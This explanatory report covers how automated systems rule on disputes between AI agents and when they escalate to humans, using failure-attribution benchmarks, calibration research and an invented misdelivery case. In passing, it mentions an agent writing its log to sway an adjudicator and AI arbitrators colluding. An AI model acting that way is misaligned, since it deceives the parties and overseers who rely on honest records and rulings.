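# Automated rulings on disputes between AI agents: calibrated confidence, escalation to humans, and the data behind both

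## What is a dispute between AI agents, and who rules on it today?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as buying goods, negotiating a price, booking freight or running code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When agents with different principals deal with one another and something goes wrong, the principals have a dispute. Courts and arbitrators can settle it, but they cost too much to use for something like a lost parcel. Several groups have therefore proposed that software should rule on some of these disputes and pass the rest to people.

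Any estimate of how many disputes there will be is a guess. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a statement of 24 June 2026, repeats a projection by the research firm Gartner that by 2028 AI agents will act as intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses, worth more than $15 trillion.

Splitting the work between software and people makes sense only if the operator can tell in advance which cases the software will probably get right. No one appears to have published a measurement of this on real disputes between agents. The nearest evidence comes from research on failure attribution (finding which agent caused a joint task to fail), studies of language models as judges, and the settlement of prediction markets, where people bet on real events. The record for the dispute systems now on offer consists of specifications and operators' manuals,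 which describe how a system should behave but give no figure for how often its rulings are right.

### Three questions in one ruling

People who argue over an agent's mistake are usually arguing over what happened, whose act was decisive, and who must pay, all at once.

Logs, messages and payment records are evidence of what happened. Attribution means identifying which agent, and which of its actions, was decisive in the failure or loss. A ruling is a decision, such as granting a refund, based on the attribution and the rules the parties agreed to. The adjudicator is the automated system that examines the evidence and proposes or issues a ruling. Escalation means sending a case to a human reviewer instead of letting the automated ruling stand.

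A probability can help with findings about what happened and whose act was decisive, because better evidence could later show those findings to be right or wrong. Calling an act decisive also takes some judgement, and if two agents both blundered, careful people may disagree about which blunder was decisive. Who must pay depends on the contract and the law. A shop that promised delivery may owe a refund for a courier's mistake, regardless of how certain anyone is that the courier was at fault. An adjudicator that names the right agent 99% of the time could still order the wrong party to pay if it applied the wrong terms.

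### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so is every number in it. A woman has her agent buy a $200 coffee grinder from an online shop. The shop runs an agent that takes orders, and a courier firm runs an agent that books deliveries. The woman lives at 14 Mill Road. The grinder goes to 9 Elm Street, which she left last spring. The logs of the three agents show this:

- **Buyer's agent:** at 10:02 it sent the order with the Mill Road address, and at 10:12 it received a shipping notice for Mill Road.
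- **Seller's agent:** at 10:02 it received the order with the Elm Street address, and at 10:05 it passed Elm Street on to the courier.
- **Shipping agent:** at 10:05 it received a booking for Mill Road, at 10:09 an amendment from the seller's agent to Elm Street, and at 10:12 it sent a notice for Elm Street.

The buyer files a claim for $200, and each of the three principals hands in a log. No two of the logs agree in full. The system computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can prove that nobody edited the log after submission, but not that the log was true when the agent wrote it.

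The adjudicator compares the logs. The courier's record of a Mill Road booking suggests that the shop had the right address at 10:05 and replaced it at 10:09, perhaps from an old customer profile. So the adjudicator attributes the failure to the seller's agent for the 10:09 amendment. It also gives each agent a raw confidence score, which is how sure it is that the agent was at fault: 0.83 for the seller's agent, 0.11 for the shipping agent and 0.06 for the buyer's agent.

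The score of 0.83 means little until someone checks it against cases with known answers. Suppose the operator has done this and found that attributions with scores near 0.83 were right 74% of the time. The calibrated probability is then 0.74. A probability is calibrated when it matches how often such findings prove correct, so about 74 of every hundred findings put at 74% should be right. A case goes to a human if its calibrated probability is below a set threshold. This operator has set the threshold at 0.90, so the grinder case escalates.

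A human reviewer asks the courier for the original amendment message, finds the digital signature of the seller's agent on it, and confirms that the agent sent it. The shop's terms require it to refund any parcel it sends to an address other than the one the buyer gave, so the reviewer orders a $200 refund. The shop has a few days to appeal to a second reviewer, whose decision would be final.

The same evidence can call for different routing under different terms, because the rule on who pays determines which probability the operator should compare with the threshold. Suppose the shop had promised a refund for every misdelivery unless the buyer's agent gave the wrong address. The refund would then depend on whether the buyer's agent made that error, and the adjudicator gave that a probability of only 0.06. If the probability is still that low after calibration, the software could refund the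 buyer at once and leave the shop and the courier to argue over the $200.

### Routing by value

The simplest way to route cases is to send disputes over small sums to software and those over large sums to people. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft protocol for trade between agents, lets a vendor set a sum below which pre-set rules may settle a dispute automatically. The vendor must disclose this and the sum in its terms; the draft's sample wording is "Disputes under $1,000 are resolved automatically". Above that sum, or when automatic resolution fails, the parties must be able to take the case to a human-mediated process. The dispute record lists the institution, its rules, the jurisdiction and where to file. A case goes through filing, evidence, review, a hearing and a ruling, which a party may appeal once.

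Such a rule uses no probabilities. It would leave the grinder case with software because $200 is less than $1,000. The three contradictory logs would make no difference unless a contradiction means that automatic resolution has "failed", a term the draft does not define.

This draft looks like a forerunner of the Legal Context Protocol, the open standard that the American Arbitration Association, a large private arbitration body, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026. Both have a vendor publish its legal terms through a file at the same fixed web path. Agent Legal Context also lists as a resource the white paper by David Fisher and Bridget McCormack that the Association presents as the companion to the new standard. The published descriptions of the launched protocol don't support the conclusion that it settles small claims automatically.

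The American Arbitration Association describes a way to prove which terms applied to a deal. Before paying, an agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a quoted fingerprint. The payment record then carries that fingerprint, so either side can later show that its copy of the terms is the one that governed. The parties choose their own governing law and method of settling disputes. In a pre-launch draft of the standard, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* treats dispute resolution as advisory and prescribes no enforcement model. The vendor's file can give little more than a method, a jurisdiction, a contact and a link to the dispute clause. For high-volume, low-value trade, the draft suggests checking before or around payment that what was delivered matches what was promised, on the ground that a dispute afterwards costs more than it recovers.

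Under the Legal Context Protocol, then, the clause the parties chose determines whether a human is brought in. If the shop's file names arbitration by people, people decide. According to an earlier copy of the protocol's site, Integra's reference software includes components for dispute resolution, and a value limit could well be set there rather than in the standard. The published design doesn't require a measured probability. In the grinder case, the protocol would help settle who must pay, because it would establish which delivery terms applied, but it wouldn't help determine who changed the address.

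### Routing by the kind of dispute

In *ADRP* (2026), Ben Stone of the company SwarmSync.AI describes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which sorts disputes into two classes. He separates them because a perfect record of an agent's actions doesn't show that those actions were what the principal wanted. "Cryptographic" disputes are those that code can decide from signed records: a broken hash chain, a revoked authorisation, timestamps in an impossible order, an agent that acted outside its purchase mandate, or external data that contradict the record. Under the protocol, code must settle these, and they may not go to arbitration. Arbitrators must rule on "semantic" disputes, which concern poor quality, ambiguous instructions, goods unfit for their purpose and, in most cases, missed deadlines.

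ADRP is one person's proposal. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lists Stone's text as an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone can post such a draft, and a listing does not mean the IETF endorses it. Version 01, dated 4 September 2026, is active, has no assigned publication stream, and is due to expire on 8 March 2027. A separate draft, the *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), had an expiry date of 17 April 2026.

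"Arbitration" in ADRP need not involve a person. For transactions of up to $1,000 in the protocol's middle tier, a panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to rule. Above $1,000, the case goes to human arbitrators, with legal review as an option. Within the semantic class, then, the transaction's value again determines whether a case goes to human arbitrators. A buyer can attach a check named "human_review_required" to an order. Despite its name, the check sends the dispute to the middle tier, whose arbitrators are AI panels made up of a "model + curated checker". The draft doesn't explain whether the checker is a person.

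Stone works through a case in which a small business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine, when the business meant Portland, Oregon. The agent flags the anomaly, but only a principal may file, so the business files and pays a $25 fee. (Agent Legal Context would let the agent file for its principal.) The AI panel finds that the order never named a state and that the agent's choice was reasonable. It returns $175 to the buyer and gives $75 to the seller, a 70/30 division of the money that should not be read as a probability. Both sides agree on what the agent did and dispute only who bears the cost of the vague instruction, so a calibrated probability of correct attribution would add almost nothing.

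The grinder case is harder for ADRP. If the order carried a machine-readable check on the delivery address, code could establish that the parcel went to the wrong place, but not which agent introduced the error. An AI panel would take the case for $20. An appeal to five arbitrators would cost $30, and neither stage requires a human. ADRP recognises only two parties, the principals of the buying and selling sides, so the courier is left out of the proceeding even though its agent holds the most informative log.

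Stone acknowledges that little is known and calls automatic resolution of more than 90% of disputes a target that depends on how well principals write their orders. He puts the rate on existing platforms such as eBay and Upwork at 60% to 95% but doesn't show the underlying data. He requires a 90-day pilot before general release, with an architectural review if fewer than 60% of disputes resolve automatically by day 60. All of these figures measure how many disputes the software closes, not how many it decides correctly. The only probabilities in the draft are two estimates, 35–45% and 25%, of whether a typical order will contain enough checks. They come from dissenting members of a "9-agent panel" in a brainstorming session. The security section lists a periodic audit of randomly chosen rulings by an independent panel as a defence against colluding arbitrators. This audit would also measure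 how often rulings are wrong.

### Routing by vote and by challenge

Other designs rule on every dispute automatically, then wait for someone to object. The Sociable (2026) reported that a consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents, on 10 July 2026. Several language models reach the verdict, with "no human required". The article discloses a commercial tie to one of the companies it covers.

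The voting system belongs to GenLayer. One validator, a network participant running an AI model, proposes a result. The other validators work through the case independently and submit encrypted votes, and the result stands if a majority agrees. Anyone may then appeal within a set window. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the appellant must post a bond, and the number of validators doubles with each round until a majority forms or every validator has taken part. A human may appeal, but the process never calls in a human to rule on the case.

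GenLayer bases the design on Condorcet's jury theorem, which it summarises as the claim that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be right than any one of them. On a yes-or-no question, the theorem also requires each juror to be right more often than not. With five validators who err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each validator is right 70% of the time, but only about 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, and larger panels make the second result worse. Models trained on similar text are also likely to share mistakes, in which case extra votes help less than they would if the errors were independent. The value of the vote therefore depends on how accurate a single model is at attribution, but GenLayer's account of the process doesn't include that figure. It also doesn't convert the vote count into a probability of being right.

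Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026), an early instruction file for agents, describes the process the parties follow. It dates from March, four months before the launch, and uses a test network with play money. Two parties write down a claim, guidelines for the AI jury and the kinds of evidence each may submit, and the claim's author can place a sum in escrow. If the two later propose the same outcome, the case closes at once. Otherwise, each submits its evidence as plain text, and the jury rules for Party A, rules for Party B, or returns "undetermined".

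An undetermined verdict is the natural place to bring in a person, since the models couldn't decide. Here the money instead goes to Party A, who created the agreement. The file's drafting advice explains "undetermined" as "neither party prevails", even though Party A gets paid. In the grinder case, whoever created the agreement would win whenever the logs favoured neither side. Like ADRP, the format allows only two parties.

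Internet Court also links to UMA, an older system that supplies facts about the world to contracts on a blockchain. UMA's optimistic oracle accepts a claim unless someone challenges it. According to UMA, a proposer states an answer and posts a bond, and anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can challenge it by posting their own bond within a fixed period. If nobody does, the proposer collects a reward. If someone does, the question goes to holders of UMA's token who have staked their tokens (locked them up as a deposit). They vote in secret, and an answer wins once it has at least 65% of the staked tokens behind it. Voters in the minority and stakers who don't vote lose part of their stake, so each staker has a reason to vote for the answer they expect the others to pick, which is hopefully the true one.

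People get involved when someone thinks a claim is wrong and will risk money to challenge it. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. This is an automation rate, the share of cases closed without human adjudication, and not a measure of accuracy. An unchallenged claim may be true, but it may also be that nobody checked it or that the stake was too small to justify a bond. With $200 at issue, the last is a real possibility. UMA can also verify events only where there is credible public evidence that voters can check for themselves, and the logs of three private firms do not qualify. UMA's process does not assign a probability to a claim.

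### Routing by confidence

One document does route cases by how confident the adjudicator is: an unsigned design sketch titled *9.3 AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*. The adjudicator treats a fact as "not established" if its confidence in that fact is below 0.7, and hands the whole case to a human if its confidence in the decision is below 0.8. The operator validates the scores on past disputes with known outcomes and recalibrates when the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of findings that prove right, goes above 0.1. The sketch also sets a limit on the value at stake, reserves some kinds of outcome for people, and flags for human decision any rule that leaves a word like "reasonable" undefined. Unlike ADRP and Internet Court, it allows any number of parties, so the courier could be one of them.

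The sketch names no author and reports no tests. Its numbers look like round figures chosen as a starting point, and they don't quite fit together. With an average gap of just under 0.1, findings stated at 0.8 could be right only 70% of the time without triggering recalibration. It includes a warning to treat confidence scores as approximate.

Still, the grinder case shows why the calibration step matters more than the exact threshold. The adjudicator's raw score of 0.83 is above the sketch's threshold of 0.8, so the software would rule alone. Calibration lowers the score to 0.74, which would send the case to a person.

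## How often can software name the responsible agent correctly?

The evidence comes from failure attribution, a field that began as a way to debug teams of AI agents that work together on one task, such as answering a research question from the web. When a team fails, someone has to read its log to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers have tried using language models to do this. In published tests, the best methods name the same agent as human experts in about 70% to 75% of logs, and the same step in about half of short logs and a third of long ones.

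### What makes an error decisive

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, some of them harmless because a later step corrects them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a decisive error by a counterfactual test. The test replaces agent i's action at step t of a failed run with a correct one, keeps everything before it, and lets the later steps adjust. If the run then succeeds, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

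*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest step from which the system cannot recover, meaning every possible continuation fails. Under this definition, a mistake isn't decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it, and if that agent misses it, the blame moves to that agent.

Different agents can be responsible for the same failure under these definitions. In the grinder case, suppose the courier's log is accurate, so the seller's agent changed the address at 10:09 and the shipping agent sent a notice for Elm Street at 10:12. Without the change, the parcel would have gone to Mill Road, so the seller's agent is responsible under the first definition. Suppose also that the parcel was still in the warehouse at 10:12 and that the buyer's agent was supposed to check shipping notices. If the buyer's agent had objected,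 it would have saved the delivery, so it is responsible under the second definition.

Both answers depend on events that never happened. It is unclear whether the seller's agent would have sent the old address again a minute later if the 10:09 amendment had failed, or whether the buyer's agent would have spotted the wrong street. The buyer's agent's own log shows a notice for Mill Road, and if that log is right, the agent had nothing to object to. The three logs can't settle these questions, and nobody can run the delivery again.

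A software team's failed run can be partly rerun. Chen and colleagues replayed failed runs up to a suspect step, steered the agent away from the supposed mistake and watched the next three steps. They stopped there because corrected runs often failed later for other reasons. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge, this check raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and in identifying the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%. Most methods skip the rerun and have a model reason about what a correction would have changed, as *Who Broke the System?* (2026) does.

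When no single correction would rescue the run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That works when failure comes in degrees, but not when the outcome is binary, such as whether a parcel reaches the right address.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for the task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each question, accounts for 126 of the runs, each with at most ten steps. Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, accounts for the other 58, which have between 5 and 130 steps. The teams were trying to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two test sets for general AI assistants.

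Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent, one step and a reason, and noted whether they were certain. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

The benchmark paper tests three ways of using a language model as judge:

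- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o when it did not know the correct answer to the team's question.

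| Method (GPT-4o) | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step, come from different methods. The first method reads the whole log at once, and the second goes through it step by step. Each figure is an average over both sets of logs and over tests with and without the correct answer. On the CaptainAgent logs without the answer, all three methods found the step less often than a random guess would, and the step-by-step method also did worse than chance at naming the agent.

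Reading the whole log helps a judge name the right agent because it can compare every agent's conduct before choosing. However, it often names the right agent while picking the wrong step. In a rerun for *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 6.9%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this can happen because one agent may speak many times in a log. The agent's name may be enough to decide who pays in a dispute, but the losing party will want to know which act it is paying for, and a ruling that cites a harmless one gives it good grounds for appeal.

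The parties to a dispute often know what the right outcome would have been, such as a parcel arriving at Mill Road, so the tests that gave the model the correct answer to the task are also relevant. Having that answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the responsible agent by 2 to 16 percentage points across all three methods. Later tests of a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found no consistent gain.

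### Newer methods and newer models

Much of the recent work reorganises the log before trying to identify the agent at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) presents one such method, EMFA. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, then links each step to the later ones that used its output. It follows these links backwards from the failure, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches yield at most four candidates, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

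In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent draws a graph of how each result influenced later ones. Another agent walks back through the graph and moves the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms the link.

The next table compares these methods with plain prompting and with CHIEF, an earlier method that also turns the log into a graph of causes. None of the judges had access to the correct answer.

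| Method | Judging model | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% | Liao and colleagues |
| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% | Bakish and colleagues |
| CHIEF, published result | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% | Bakish and colleagues |
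| CHIEF, rerun | Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 45.2% | 51.7% | 19.0% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Adaptive Influence Graph | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 24.1% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Adaptive Influence Graph | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% | Bakish and colleagues |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |

Better models have helped most with finding the responsible step. With plain prompting, Opus 5 finds it about three times as often as GPT-4o on the CaptainAgent logs and about four times as often on the Magentic-One logs. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent is about 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's on the shorter CaptainAgent logs and almost the same on the longer Magentic-One logs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra alongside Opus 5 on the CaptainAgent logs. Across repeated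 runs, the two models found the step in 45% to 50% of cases. GPT-5.5 had already reached 45%.

Small differences in the table mean little. Three papers report that GPT-4o, nominally the same model each time, named the correct agent in 48.3%, 53.4% and 59.8% of the same Magentic-One logs when given each log in full. There are only 58 of these logs, so a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way as an estimate of accuracy on similar new logs. The logs and labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them, which would inflate their scores.

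A method's accuracy doesn't carry over between models. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on GLM-4.7, a newer open-weight model, instead of GPT-4o, its accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell from 66.7% to 53.6% on the CaptainAgent logs. CHIEF scored about 20 points lower on the Magentic-One logs with Opus 5 than in its published result with DeepSeek-V3.2. An operator would have to test its own combination of model, prompt and method, and retest after changing any of them.

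Zhang and colleagues grouped the Magentic-One logs by length and found that accuracy on both the agent and the step fell as the logs got longer. In the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never identified the step. Liao and colleagues report that EMFA loses less accuracy on the step, but that both EMFA and CHIEF lose accuracy on the agent in some of the longer groups. Each group holds only 9 to 11 logs, so a single log changes the score by about 10 points.

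Accuracy also depends on where in the run the error occurs. On newer Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues found the right step for 8% of errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early planning mistake may show only much later, after other agents have built on it. The grinder case, with seven log entries and three agents, is closer in size to the CaptainAgent logs, which average 3.6 agents. A dispute over a month of negotiation would look more like the long logs.

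An operator that let software with 70% accuracy rule on every dispute would blame the wrong agent in three cases out of ten. But the software could be 95% accurate on half the cases and 45% accurate on the other half, and the first half might be worth automating if the software could identify those cases.

### When careful people disagree

All these scores rest on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption most directly, arguing that the choice of culprit depends on what the reader thinks the team should have done. An analyst who expects the team to search the web first blames the agent that started writing code, while another who finds the code acceptable blames a later step.

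MP-Bench contains 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Three experts read every log separately and marked each step that they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

Those figures overstate how much people would disagree about a ruling. The annotators could mark as many steps as they liked instead of choosing one, and two people who mark different steps by the same agent still agree on whom to blame. Chen and colleagues did ask for a single agent and a single step. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They also describe dividing the logs among the three annotators in that round,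 so it is unclear how many logs more than one person labelled. Still, people seem to agree more about which agent was at fault than about which step was decisive, and fall well short of full agreement on either.

MP-Bench uses a metric called nDCG to score a model's ranked list of suspect steps. The list ranks steps by the share of the model's repeated runs that name them, and the true ranking uses the share of annotators who marked them. Each listed step receives credit in proportion to its support among the annotators, divided by log₂(position + 1) so that steps further down the list count less. The score is the total credit divided by the highest total possible.

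Suppose all three experts mark step 4, two mark step 7 and one marks step 2. A model lists step 7 first and step 4 second, and leaves out step 2. In the simplest version of the score, its credit is 0.67 + 1/1.58, or about 1.30. A perfect list would get 1 + 0.67/1.58 + 0.33/2, or about 1.59. Dividing the first total by the second gives the model a score of 0.82, even though its first choice was wrong by the experts' ranking.

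One version of this measure covers the top five steps and gives extra weight to widely supported ones. On it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the CaptainAgent logs and 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random lists. Combining it with two OpenAI models raised the scores to as much as 0.82 and 0.50. In and colleagues conclude that earlier poor results came largely from the design of the benchmarks and that the models are capable enough.

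That reading is fair for debugging, because a developer can investigate five suspects and still save a lot of time if the real fault is second on the list, but an adjudicator has to hold one agent responsible. Accuracy on a single labelled step does understate how much models detect, but an operator can't tell from a good nDCG score how often the first agent on the list is the right one.

### What a probability of being correct would measure

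If careful people can defend different answers, "correct" must be defined before anyone can estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. In Who&When, an answer is correct if it matches the single label that three experts settled on. *DeFA* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a larger successor that includes planted faults, accepts several answers for some logs. *ASCon* (2026) treats the answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps. Other methods return a set of suspect steps, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the labelled step.

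Under any of these definitions, a calibrated probability is the probability that the software agrees with the people who labeled the data. The better those people could determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, the closer this is to the probability that the software is right about the failure.

The probability also depends on which people judge the case, and how many. Suppose the calibrated 0.74 for the seller's agent in the grinder case is the probability that a single qualified reviewer would blame that agent. If three such reviewers judged independently, a majority would blame it with probability 0.83. With seven reviewers the figure would be 0.92, which is above the operator's threshold of 0.90. With the same evidence, the case would go to a human if the probability referred to one reviewer or a majority of three, but stay with the software if it referred to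 a majority of seven. An operator therefore has to state whose verdict the probability predicts, and test it against the same kind of verdict.

When reviewers would split three to one, software that predicts a single reviewer's verdict cannot give any verdict a calibrated probability above 0.75. Cases on which people disagree therefore go to a human, even if the software has read the log perfectly. Predicting a large panel's verdict would hide that disagreement.

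Contracts can remove some of this uncertainty beforehand. Whoever labels a benchmark case has to guess whether the buyer's agent should have checked the shipping notice, but the shop's terms could state that the agent had no duty to check. The 10:12 notice would then be irrelevant to deciding who was to blame.

### One team's log and rival parties' records

Each benchmark log records one team working for one user. A single system writes the log, and the judge can take it as a true record of what the agents produced. In a dispute, each party submits its own record and stands to gain or lose money depending on how the judge interprets it. None of these benchmarks includes two contradictory accounts of the same event, so none measures how well a judge decides which log to believe, which the grinder adjudicator had to do first.

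The closest evidence concerns incomplete records. Who&When logs show what each agent produced but omit the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. They collected 220 failed runs with inputs, tool records and system settings, then removed parts of the records. With the full records, GPT-4o named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and settings, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. In these tests, GPT-4o had the correct answer or test result and could look up parts of the log as needed.

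In the grinder case, the missing input was the original amendment message, and the human reviewer resolved the dispute by asking the courier for it. The experiment removed the same kinds of information for every agent, but a party to a dispute can choose what to leave out and would probably omit whatever hurts its case. Selective records could therefore reduce accuracy more than these figures suggest. A party might also write its log to sway the adjudicator, which an agent in a debugging test has no reason to do.

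Timing is also simpler in the benchmarks, where one agent acts at a time and the steps are numbered in order in the log. But the buyer, shop and courier each keep their own clock, so even the order of the 10:05 booking and the 10:09 amendment depends on trusting the courier's clock.

Disputes may be easier in some respects. The adjudicator only needs to identify the right principal, so confusing two agents that work for the same firm doesn't matter. It can also ask for more evidence, and signed messages can prove who sent what. Nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh the ways in which disputes are harder. Bakish and colleagues, who designed their method for developers, warn against treating its output as a definitive finding of blame where a mistake could have serious consequences.

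The benchmarks also contain only real failures, and every label names one of the agents. In some disputes no agent will be at fault, because the buyer claimed for a parcel that did arrive or typed the wrong address. Testing on these logs alone doesn't show whether a system can recognize such cases.

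## How does a confidence score become a probability one can rely on?

To identify the disputes that software can decide alone, an operator needs to have a confidence score for each one and check those scores against cases with known answers. The evidence on how such scores perform comes from automated judging, exam questions, fact-checking questions, and one study of failure attribution, not from disputes between agents.

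### Where the raw score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that this adds little overhead and works with any model that returns text. But models are usually overconfident and give too many high, round numbers. Small models are especially overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. When Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

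Newer large models do better, and the prompt matters a lot. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested up to 18 models as judges of summaries and chatbot answers. One of the prompts warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and made it argue for both answers before choosing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks that ask whether a source supports a text, Hsiao's prompts cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The newer models kept their accuracy under these instructions, while older ones lost some. Because a few lines of prompt can change the gap this much, a calibration done with one prompt can't be trusted for another. Hsiao also excluded tasks with a checkable answer, and many agent tasks are of that kind.

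A score can also come from the probabilities a language model computes for its next token (a word or part of one). If the prompt makes the adjudicator answer with a single label, such as "seller", "courier" or "buyer", the operator can read the probability of each label. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's stated confidence. It computes the average Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), where P(d) is the probability that the digit d follows "0.". A model that puts 60% on the digit 9 and 40% on the digit 7 gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87, instead of the "0.9" it would have written.

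Not every operator can use this method. Hsiao reports that Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro. Token probabilities are also not reliably better than stated confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested the older GPT-4o on three sets of claims. The model's stated confidence was off by 20 to 40 points on average, and a score based on token probabilities was off by 22 to 41. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators always specify which signal they tested.

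Another way to get a confidence score is to run the adjudicator many times on the same case and take the share of runs that name the same agent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. These models date from 2025, but a smaller test of newer Anthropic models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6.

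Part of this agreement came from the order of the answer options rather than the content of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it gave the same answer in every order on only 35% of the questions. An adjudicator that always reads the parties in the same order could similarly name the same party fifty times because of that order. Varying the order between runs would at least expose this.

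Agreement among different models can be stronger evidence, but, as with GenLayer's validators, shared mistakes weaken it. For example, a yes-or-no question might start at even odds and go to five models that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3, so five matching votes give odds of about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. If all five models make the same mistakes, five matching votes count as one, and the probability is 70%. Ding's results suggest that real panels fall between these cases. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. Those figures come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and the result for Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant.

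The vote count is even harder to interpret when the models discuss a case before voting, because one model's early, confident mistake can spread to the others. Lin and colleagues describe a method that removes messages from the discussion, checks which votes would have changed, and discounts those votes.

No source of confidence scores is clearly best. Ding compared stated confidence, agreement across runs, and the probability GPT-4.1 mini gave to "True" when shown its own answer. All three were poorly calibrated. A combination of their rankings did better than any one alone, but with only 50 questions, the differences could be due to chance.

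### Calibration and discrimination

Let c be the confidence attached to a finding, and let Y be 1 if the finding is correct and 0 if it isn't. The confidence is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the system uses.

With a limited number of cases, the operator has to group similar scores to check this. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by the size of the group:

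ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − m_b|

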